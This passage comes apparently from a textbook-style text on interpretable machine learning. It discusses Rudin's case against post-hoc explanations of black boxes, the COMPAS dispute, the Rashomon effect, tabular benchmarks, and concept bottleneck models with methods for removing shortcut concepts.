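Editing a readable model can lower its test score, as it did for the earthquake sites in Christchurch. If readable models were also much less accurate before any editing, hospitals and courts would have a good reason to prefer black boxes. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) accepts that readable models are as accurate in some applications, but calls restricting machine learning to them "often a severe limitation". Rudin thinks the conflict between accuracy and readability is mostly a myth, and her case against explaining black boxes depends partly on this claim.

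### Rudin's argument

By "explanation", Rudin means a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. Her argument has five steps:

1. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, people could use the explanation and throw the black box away.
2. Any other explanation is wrong on some inputs. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users don't know when.
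3. They therefore can't trust the explanation in a given case, so they can't trust the black box either.
4. A readable model is its own explanation, so it avoids this problem, and it is often just as accurate.
5. People should therefore use readable models for high-stakes decisions wherever these are as accurate.

She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

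### The dispute over COMPAS

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused it of racial bias. According to Rudin, ProPublica built a linear model of the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

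A made-up score shows how this mistake can happen. The score depends only on age, and gives 8 points to 20-year-olds and 2 points to people aged 30 or 40. In the data, everyone aged 20 or 40 belongs to group A and everyone aged 30 belongs to group B. This linear formula reproduces every score in the data:

score = 14 − 0.3 × age − 3 × (1 for group B, 0 for group A)

Belonging to group B seems to lower the score by 3 points, although the real score ignores the group. The group term only corrects for the straight line's poor fit to the real effect of age. Testing a 30-year-old from group A would expose the error, because the real score is 2 and the formula gives 5. An explanation can therefore agree perfectly with a model on all the available data and still misdescribe how the model works.

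Rudin's objection does not rule out bias in COMPAS, because outsiders can't inspect the model. It also does not settle whether COMPAS makes more mistakes about one racial group than another, which people can measure without knowing how the model works.

COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. Rudin says its documentation indicates that people could read the model if the company published it. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if staff mistyped 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error.

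She compares COMPAS with a short rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. This is good evidence that COMPAS gains little from its extra factors, but it doesn't show that the list would match the best possible black box.

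### Can a partial explanation be enough?

An explanation can be exactly right about one question without reproducing the model's predictions, though the first step of the argument assumes it must reproduce them. In the invented knee network, covering the hospital tag lowers one patient's probability of severe arthritis from 0.80 to 0.30. This fact about the network is true and useful, but nobody could use it to grade another knee. Similarly, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that software can calculate SHAP values exactly for large collections of decision trees.

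Rudin prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends". If everyone used those names, part of the disagreement would disappear, and people could discuss whether a particular summary is good enough for a particular decision.

The second and third steps are stronger for some uses than for others. Doctors rely on tests they know are sometimes wrong, and an explanation with a known error rate can be useful in the same way. A method that is right 90% of the time could help the engineer decide which parts of the X-ray to cover first, because covering them will expose any mistake. A defendant whose parole depends on a single explanation may have no way to check it. He also can't tell from the average error rate whether his case is one of the errors, which may be concentrated among unusual people.

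The error rate also has to measure the right thing. The formula for the made-up score made no errors on the data, but it was wrong about what the score used.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to critics who fault these explanations for only approximating a black box. It argues that approximations can still improve users' understanding, make clinicians working with AI more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. The claim about clinicians' accuracy has to be tested in experiments.

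Rudin herself accepts that imperfect explanations can reveal shortcuts. She notes that the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on some X-rays to indicate the type of equipment. She thinks this problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". Her claim about explainable models seems too optimistic, because explanations often failed to reveal planted shortcuts in later experiments.

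### Accurate tools that nobody can explain

An untrustworthy explanation also doesn't mean the black box is untrustworthy, because people can have other evidence that it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. By contrast, surgeons relied on a plausible theory when they removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, until clinical trials showed that removing the extra tissue did not prevent the cancer from returning.

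Defenders of opaque medical tools conclude that hospitals should judge them as they judge drugs, by testing a tool for a specific use, comparing it with the alternatives, and continuing to check it after they adopt it. A readable but less accurate tool harms patients by missing more disease or sending more healthy people for unnecessary tests. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that several authors think prioritizing interpretability may be a "lethal prejudice". It replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even when black boxes are more accurate, and that this preference matters for how designers build these systems.

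Some medical researchers also think post-hoc explanations add little to proper testing. If a tool has done well in careful tests at many hospitals, a heatmap that may be unfaithful gives little extra assurance. Without such results, a convincing heatmap could lead people to overlook the lack of evidence.

This is a strong argument for testing, but drugs are an imperfect comparison. Aspirin acts on the body, which works much the same way everywhere, while a network may rely on a tag that only one hospital uses. The pneumonia network would have done well in a trial at its two training hospitals and worse in Indiana. A good trial therefore has to include places where the shortcut no longer works, and these are easier to choose with some idea of what the shortcut might be, which even an unreliable explanation could provide.

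### Why a simple, accurate model often exists

The fourth step, that readable models are often just as accurate, is a claim about data. There is also a theoretical reason to expect it. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives a formal definition of the set of good models:

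Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the expected loss of model f (its average penalty for errors on new cases), and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. The user chooses the margin θ. If the best model misclassifies 27% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 28%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that falls inside this set.

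Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why noise tends to enlarge the set. An outcome is noisy if cases with identical recorded features can turn out differently, as when only one of two patients with the same measurements dies. Her explanation runs as follows:

1. Noise makes the measured loss vary more. For example, with 1,000 test patients, an error rate near 27% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a rate near 1%.
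2. Models therefore generalize less well, and the analyst sees worse results on test data.
3. The analyst responds by choosing from a simpler collection of models.
4. In this simpler collection, a larger share of the models perform about as well as the best one.

A large set is more likely to contain a simple model because simple models can often approximate complex ones. Suppose a good but complex model has a risk curve for age with many small wiggles. If the set is large enough to contain every model with a curve close to this one, it also contains a model with a smoother curve through the middle of the wiggles, and perhaps one whose curve has only a few steps.

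In credit scoring, some transparent models have been about as accurate as black boxes. Rudin cites Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO), who found that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict who would default on a loan and then explain it. Rudin, Barnett and colleagues report in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a decision tree with seven end points was right 72% of the time on the competition's data, compared with 73% for the best black box.

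Better algorithms are part of the reason such a small tree can do so well. Older methods such as CART, from 1984, choose one split at a time and never reconsider it, so a poor early choice can spoil the whole tree. Newer methods search for the tree that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of end points

With λ = 0.01, an extra end point is worth adding only if it reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. Breiman thought trees were easy to read but only moderately accurate. Rudin replies that Breiman was judging trees built by CART, which may have missed better ones.

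The theory applies only when there is enough noise and simple models can approximate the complex ones. It doesn't guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists for a particular dataset, or that anyone can find it quickly. A small loss of accuracy can still do harm, because one percentage point means 1,000 extra errors among 100,000 patients.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that a simple model is free of shortcuts. A Rashomon set may contain both models that use the hospital tag and models that ignore it, or it may contain only models that use it. In the pneumonia study, the hospital alone predicted pneumonia so well that a model ignoring it would probably have scored much worse on images from the same hospitals. The engineer might have to accept a lower test score to get a model that works at other hospitals.

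### Current comparisons on tables

Large benchmarks now allow a more direct test. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 that met its criteria, such as coming from a real prediction task and having between 500 and 250,000 training rows. It rates methods with the Elo system, best known from chess. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time. The rating of a random forest with default settings is set at 1,000.

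*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings for 99 entries as of late October 2026. The table below shows the strongest versions of the EBM, LightGBM and the linear model, each of which combines several models with tuned settings.

| Method | All 51 datasets | Predicting a number (13) | Predicting a category (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 |
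| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,515 | 1,416 |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | 1,150 | 1,302 |
| Linear model | 988 | 435 | 1,070 |

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on many tables. It uses the labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

These ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM about 71% of the time and Kumo-Tabular would beat it about 98% of the time. The EBM's disadvantage is larger on datasets with numeric outcomes, though there are only 13 of these. Its rating may also overstate the performance of the single EBM a person would read, because a combination of several EBMs is harder to inspect.

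Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size, so they can make a small but consistent advantage look large. The leaderboard also compares each model's error with that of the best method for each dataset. On average, the best method's error is 21% lower than the EBM's, 17% lower than LightGBM's and 4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. The EBM is therefore fairly close to boosted trees but clearly behind the best foundation model. If we measure error as 1 minus AUC, cutting it by 21% would raise an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.88.

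Additive models did better in comparisons with weaker competitors. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM as consistently competitive with XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on datasets about income and heart disease. TabArena also rates the two methods closely when neither is tuned, with 1,192 for the EBM and 1,209 for XGBoost. Other researchers cite the results of *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), which also studied additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off. But the study first appeared in September 2024, before the foundation models that now lead the rankings.

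The new ratings are evidence against one of Rudin's claims. In 2025 she wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems", and that they can't make one. Pretrained networks now lead on TabArena, where most problems are presumably noisy because the benchmark leaves out datasets whose outcomes come from a deterministic formula.

The TabArena ratings include no optimized sparse trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested such trees and 15 other readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories. Methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much less accurate readable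 models are.

A more basic problem is that TabArena splits each dataset at random, so a method could raise its score by exploiting shortcuts. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets and splits some of them by group or time. Foundation models lead there too, so random splits probably don't explain their whole advantage. But those results don't include the EBM, so we can't tell whether it would catch up on these harder tests.

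Rudin also replies that comparisons on fixed data leave out one of the main benefits of a readable model. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't allow for improving the features in this way. Rudin's experience is a good reason to train a readable model, but a team could use that model to clean up the data and then deploy a foundation model trained on the result.

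Some researchers are trying to combine the two kinds of model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. People can read these curves, but the additive form still limits what the model can represent.

### Images and text

Rudin does not claim that a short rule list could compete on images or text, and a model that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Labels for these tasks are also much less noisy, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so her theory gives less reason to expect a simple model to match a large neural network.

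Rudin's alternative is to build a readable step into the network. A prototype network compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training images, such as the typical head of a clay-colored sparrow, then adds up the weighted similarities to decide on the species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. The similarities are part of the actual computation, but a deep network still calculates them, so a person can't see why two heads receive a high similarity score. A concept bottleneck, another design with a readable step, can lose accuracy if its list leaves out a concept needed for the task, and making language models readable can also reduce their performance.

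Many medical images fall between these cases, because the input is pixels but the outcome is uncertain. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports on Rudin's April 2026 keynote, which discussed a widely used black box that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms years in advance. Her team discovered that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, and used this to build a much simpler model that performed "nearly as well". This doesn't show equal accuracy, and the team had to work out what the black box was doing before they could replace it.

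In the same keynote, she argued that where outcomes are uncertain, institutions have no justification for defaulting to black boxes when readable models perform just as well. She also proposed that software should return every sufficiently good model, so users can choose one that fits their knowledge and values. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) makes this more practical for sparse decision trees, with an algorithm that usually finds almost all the good trees using far less time and memory than earlier methods. If the engineer knew that the hospital column was a problem, she could search these trees for an accurate one that doesn't use it.

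The condition that readable models perform "just as well" matters more now than when Rudin first made her argument, because foundation models have since come to outperform them on many tabular datasets. Her milder proposal, that organizations be required to report the accuracy of readable models alongside that of a black box, seems easier to defend today. Buyers could then see how much accuracy, if any, they would give up for readability.

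## How do concept bottleneck models work, and do they avoid shortcuts?

To use a glass-box model on knee X-rays, the engineer needs radiologists to fill in a table of findings for every patient. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a neural network fills in the table instead, and a second, usually much simpler model predicts the grade from it. People may be able to understand how the second model makes its predictions, but the neural network is still a black box.

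By 2009, researchers had built models like this to recognize faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea and tested it systematically in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

### From image to concepts to label

The prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g is the network that turns it into a list of concept scores, and f turns those scores into a label. Everything that f receives about the image has to pass through the concept scores, which is why the design is called a bottleneck.

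Suppose a knee model has two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and this formula for severe arthritis:

score = 1.5 × spur + 2.0 × narrowing − 2.0

For one patient, the network predicts 0.1 for bone spurs and 0.8 for narrowing of the joint. The score is −0.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. A radiologist then notices a spur that the network missed and changes the 0.1 to 1. The score rises to 1.1 and the probability to about 75%. Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the output is called an intervention.

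Interventions also let users ask what-if questions about the model. If the radiologist leaves the spur at 0.1 and sets the narrowing to 0, the probability falls to about 14%, so the original prediction depended mostly on the narrowing. This shows how the model's prediction would change, not how the patient's disease would. For example, Koh and colleagues note that swelling might predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

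When someone corrects one concept score in an ordinary CBM, the other scores don't change. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small module to a trained CBM that estimates how concepts vary together. If spurs and narrowing usually occur together, correcting the spur score might also raise the narrowing score from 0.8 to 0.9, and the probability would be about 79% instead of 75%. On bird photographs, the module raised the average accuracy over a full course of corrections from 95.5% to 96.8%. But if a correlation between concepts only reflects which patients a hospital treats, correcting one concept could introduce errors into others.

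An intervention corrects only one prediction. If the network missed the spur because the X-ray had no hospital tag, it will probably make the same mistake on the next X-ray without a tag.

### Two losses and three ways to train

To train a CBM, developers need images labelled with both the concepts and the final answer. The concept loss, L_C, measures how far the predicted concepts are from the annotated ones. The task loss, L_Y, measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use them:

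- **Independent training** fits g to the annotated concepts and fits f to the true concept values. In use, f receives g's imperfect predictions, which it never saw in training.
- **Sequential training** fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can learn to give less weight to a concept that g predicts badly.
- **Joint training** fits both at once by minimizing L_Y + λ × L_C.

A large λ gives priority to accurate concepts. If λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network, and nothing makes its middle layer match the named concepts. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tested the effect of reducing the weight on the concepts in an artificial task. The models still predicted the label almost perfectly, but their concept scores agreed with the true concepts no better than chance.

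The training method also affects how the model can learn a shortcut. In independent and sequential training, g never learns from the grade, so it will use the hospital tag only if the tag helps predict a concept. In joint training, g can also reduce the task loss by encoding information about the tag in the concept scores, which is a form of leakage.

### Results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays, with four grades of arthritis and ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing at particular places in the joint, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee column below gives the root mean square error, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake, measured in grades.

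| Model | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network also trained on concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The knee task suits the design unusually well because radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade. The sequential CBM needed about a quarter of the knee data to match the ordinary network.

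The network in the last row also learned to predict the concepts, but it did not have to use them to predict the label. It beat the ordinary network on both tasks, so part of the CBMs' advantage on knees probably comes from the additional concept labels rather than the bottleneck.

Training a network on concepts also made the concepts easier to read from it. The CBMs got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong. Linear classifiers trained to find the concepts in an ordinary network's activations, a method much like TCAV, got about 9% wrong.

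The team simulated interventions by copying the true concept values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after the team corrected several groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours. The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and the researchers gave every bird of a species the same concept values.

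Interventions did not always help. In a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, they slightly increased the error, because the concept scores had diverged from the true concepts. Interventions also worked less well when f was linear than when it was a small three-layer neural network, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The main knee models used the small network, so even their second step was not a formula a person could read.

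### Changing the backgrounds

To test whether the models relied on a shortcut, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own type of background; all robins might appear against the sky, for example. The researchers shuffled the backgrounds in the test images, so a network that had learned to recognize robins by the sky would fail.

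| Model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.7% | – |
| Joint CBM | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The CBMs' error rate was 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, although they had been less accurate on the original photographs. This is direct evidence that training through concepts can reduce reliance on a shortcut. The researchers attribute this to many species sharing a concept such as black wings, so that the network sees the concept against many backgrounds and the background is a weaker clue to any one concept than to the species.

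The CBMs still got almost half of the birds wrong, compared with 20% to 24% on the original photographs. Some of the increase may be due to the pasted images looking unnatural. But the shortcut was also still available. Every bird of a species had the same concept labels and the same kind of background, so in training the background determined all 112 concepts. A network could learn that black wings go with a particular set of backgrounds, though this is harder than learning one background per species.

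Koh and colleagues call this a "toy experiment" and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. The published comparison also leaves out the ordinary network that learned concepts as a side task, so we can't tell whether the bottleneck reduced the errors or the concept labels would have done so without the bottleneck.

Training on concepts might protect a knee model from shortcuts less than it protected the bird models. Suppose half the knees have severe arthritis, and the hospital tag appears on all of those and on no others. If 80% of the severe knees and 30% of the others have bone spurs, a network that uses only the tag can get every grade right but only 75% of the spurs. To do better on spurs, it has to use the image of the bone. If the figures are instead 98% and 2%, the tag alone predicts spurs correctly for 98% of knees, and the network gains little from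 using anything else. Medical concepts often become more common as a disease gets worse, so a shortcut that predicts the grade may also predict most of the concepts well.

Measuring concept accuracy would not reveal the problem if the test images came from the same hospitals. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found that models could predict concepts and labels accurately even when the evidence they used for a concept lay largely outside the part of the image that showed it. One of their measures is the share of a concept's positive attribution that falls inside the correct region. This measure uses a post-hoc method to check a built-in explanation, so some of the apparent failures could be errors in the attribution maps.

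### Learning the concepts from other data

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, ran a test closer to the engineer's problem. They assembled ten datasets of chest X-rays and skin images in which the diagnosis was correlated with a factor such as age, sex or hospital. In one dataset, the positive X-rays came from one collection and the negative ones from another. When they reversed the correlation in the test images, the performance of existing models fell by more than 63% on average.

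Their own CBM, KnoBo, outperformed fine-tuned networks on the reversed images by 41.8% for X-rays and 22.9% for skin, and did only slightly worse on images like those used in training. The team used a language model to turn medical documents into concept questions, such as whether an X-ray shows "ground-glass opacity", a hazy area in the lung. They then trained a detector for each concept on a separate collection of images with written reports. They also used the language model to label whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis, and training penalized weights that departed from these labels.

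KnoBo therefore combines a bottleneck with additional medical data and knowledge, so its advantage over a fine-tuned network doesn't show how much the bottleneck contributed. The separate collection is probably important, because a detector can't learn the false link between hospital and diagnosis from images that don't contain it. The engineer could similarly train her bone spur detector on X-rays from hospitals that don't use the tag.

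### Concepts without expert labels

Most image collections have no concept labels, and experts are expensive. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid labelling the training images by adding the bottleneck to a network that someone has already trained. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images with and without it, which can come from another dataset, and find a concept vector v in the network's activations, as in TCAV. The concept's score for a new image is

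s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where a is the list of activations for the image and ‖v‖ is the length of the vector. If a = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. A linear model with few non-zero weights then predicts the label from the scores.

If there are no example images either, the concept vector can come from text. The CLIP model places images and text in the same space, so a picture of stripes lies near the word "stripes". When CLIP is the original network, its vector for the concept's name can serve as the concept vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found this less reliable for specialized medical terms.

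The accuracy of a post-hoc CBM depends heavily on its list of concepts. With 170 general visual concepts, accuracy on a dataset of everyday images in 100 classes fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. With eight medical concepts, the AUC for detecting malignant skin lesions fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. On a second skin dataset, it fell from 0.821 to 0.736. The researchers also describe this result as matching the original model, although the loss is considerable.

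A hybrid version adds a second predictor that uses the network's activations directly to correct the first one's errors. This raised accuracy on the 100 classes to 68.0%. But the correction bypasses the concepts, so the concept weights no longer explain the whole prediction.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automate the list of concepts as well:

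1. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter most in recognizing each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Software removes duplicates, long phrases and concepts that are too close to the class names.
2. They run the training images through the network and record its activations. CLIP scores how well each image matches each concept.
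3. They learn weights that turn the activations into concept scores whose pattern across the images resembles CLIP's, and drop any concept for which the match is poor.
4. They train a linear final layer with about 25 to 35 non-zero weights for each class.

The concept bottleneck model classified 72.0% of ImageNet images correctly using 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On birds, it classified 74.3% correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original.

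No expert checks the concept scores against the images, so CLIP's mistakes can carry over into the bottleneck. Asking what is commonly seen around a class can also introduce shortcuts. For boats, an obvious answer is water, and a model that then recognizes boats by the water still uses the shortcut, although it lists "water" among its reasons. Oikarinen and colleagues left out the question about surroundings for the bird classes.

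In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue that CBMs with expert-labelled concepts can also learn shortcuts, and that models which find their own concepts make those shortcuts more explicit. For example, if an expert's list contains only medical findings, a network that uses a hospital tag would have to represent it under the name of one of those findings.

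### Copying a black box

A bottleneck can also learn shortcuts from another model. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to build small bottlenecks by imitating a black box, called the teacher. The method starts from thousands of unnamed features that a sparse autoencoder has found in a network's activations. In each round, it looks for images on which the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher, and for parts of those images that the teacher uses and the bottleneck doesn't. Of the features active in those parts, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference. Software names the chosen features at the end.

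Across six image datasets, this took 145 concepts on average, and accuracy was 0.4 percentage points below the teacher's. For a simple task with ten classes, 34 concepts were enough.

The method selects features that help to reproduce the teacher's output, even if the teacher has no good reason to use them. If the engineer's network relies on the hospital tag and the autoencoder has a feature for tags, the method will probably select that feature early. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck will reproduce a teacher's shortcut, and warn against treating a compact, coherent bottleneck as proof that the teacher has none. They train the final predictor on the true labels rather than the teacher's answers, but this doesn't help if the tag predicts the labels in the training data.

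They also expect shortcuts to be easier to spot in a small bottleneck. This is plausible for 34 concepts, but the skin lesion model needed 447, and the paper reports no experiment in which people looked for a shortcut. If the pool has no feature for the tag, a reviewer won't find one, even though a combination of other features might act as a proxy for it.

### Removing an undesired concept

Once someone recognizes a bad concept, the simplest correction is to set its weight to zero. Unlike an intervention, this changes every prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried it in ten situations where a shortcut held only in the training images. In one, every table in the training photographs had a dog beside it, but none in the test photographs did.

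| | Post-hoc CBM | Hybrid version |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Concept removed | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Concept removed, other weights rescaled | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Retrained on images like the test images | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Rescaling helps because removing a concept lowers the total score of the affected class. If "dog" had a weight of 3 for tables, and "legs" and "wood" had weights of 2 and 1, removing "dog" would halve the total weight, and the model would recognize too few tables. Doubling the other two weights restores the total. The hybrid gained less, and the researchers suspect that the part that bypasses the bottleneck still contained information about the dog.

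In that test the researchers knew which concept to remove. They then asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to edit models without telling them what the shortcut was. For each of nine models, participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed between three and four on average, in about 34 seconds. Accuracy on that class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Every participant improved the average accuracy.

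This is better evidence about unsuspected shortcuts than most heatmap studies provide, because the participants had to pick out the bad concepts themselves. But they knew their job was to remove concepts, and the shortcuts were objects with ordinary names, such as a cat next to a keyboard. The hybrid gained almost as much here as the plain version (9.4 versus 9.9 percentage points), so the part outside the bottleneck does not always undo the edit.

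### Why a shortcut comes back

Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why removing a concept may not be enough. Other concepts may carry some of the same information, so part of the shortcut remains. The model may also have relied on the removed concept so heavily that it never learned to use better ones.

Retraining deals with the second problem but can make the first one worse. If the training images haven't changed, the background still predicts the label, and the model can still use it through another concept. In one of their experiments, a model used concepts such as "beach" and "lake" to recognize waterbirds. After users removed the background concepts and the researchers retrained the model in the ordinary way, "water" became one of the main reasons for its predictions. A model that distinguished cats from dogs replaced "bookcase" with "bedroom", an equally good clue that a photograph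 was taken indoors. Additive models have the same problem when someone deletes a column and retrains.

Their remedy, CBDebug, changes the training data after the user has marked the undesired concepts. It has three steps.

In the labeling step, the model scores every training image for each marked concept. If a user has rejected "beach" and "forest", these scores roughly indicate each image's background, so no one has to label it.

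**Reweight.** The software makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that the marked concepts no longer predict the class. It then trains a classifier to tell whether a combination of concept scores and label came from the shuffled copy. If the classifier gives a probability η that it did, the image gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

Combinations that are rare in the real data but common in the shuffled copy, such as a waterbird on land, get large weights. Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights for one user's choices on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land.

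| | Training images | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 |

Before weighting, 5% of the waterbird images had a land background. Weighting gave these images about 39% of the waterbirds' total weight. For landbirds, the share of the total weight on images with a land background fell only from 95% to about 88%. The background therefore still helps distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, though much less than before.

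In the **augment** step, the software adds a marked concept to some of the images with low weights. For example, it might add a faint overlay of bamboo to an image of a waterbird over water and keep the image's label. The training images then include waterbirds with both kinds of background. Finally, the researchers retrain the model on the altered and weighted images.

### How well removal and retraining worked

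Six computer science graduate students marked the undesired concepts in PIP-Net, which uses patches of training images as its concepts, and in a post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are expressed in words. The models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds and cats from dogs. In the cat and dog task, the shortcut was whether the photograph was taken indoors or outdoors. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of images it classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

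| Method | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| Reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Augmentation only | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
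| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

ProtoPDebug, an earlier method, penalizes a model for responding to patches that users have rejected. CBDebug did better than the original model in all four cases, by up to 26.1 percentage points. Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but made the post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra think this is because the post-hoc CBM used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, so it had few others to use.

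The results varied a lot between sessions. For the post-hoc CBM on birds, the standard deviation was about 16 points for CBDebug and 15 for reweighting alone, so reweighting's lead there is weak evidence that it works better. Human feedback also didn't always make much difference. Learning from Failure, which estimates without human feedback which images contradict a shortcut, based on the course of training, reached 56.0% with PIP-Net on cats and dogs, close to CBDebug's 57.3%. On birds it reached 75.4%, four points below CBDebug.

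The researchers also had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, mark the concepts of post-hoc CBMs. With CBDebug, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 58.3% on birds and from 84.5% to 87.5% on cats and dogs. Another model used people's gender as a shortcut to predict whether they had blonde or dark hair. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but its average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, the AUC rose from 0.393, which is worse than guessing, to 0.580. Reweighting alone again did slightly better than the full method on birds and hair.

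Models with better accuracy on the worst group did not always have sensible reasons for their predictions. After CBDebug, the hair model no longer used "male face" as a main reason for predicting dark hair. Its top five concepts included "dark color", but also "granite", "mirror" and "house".

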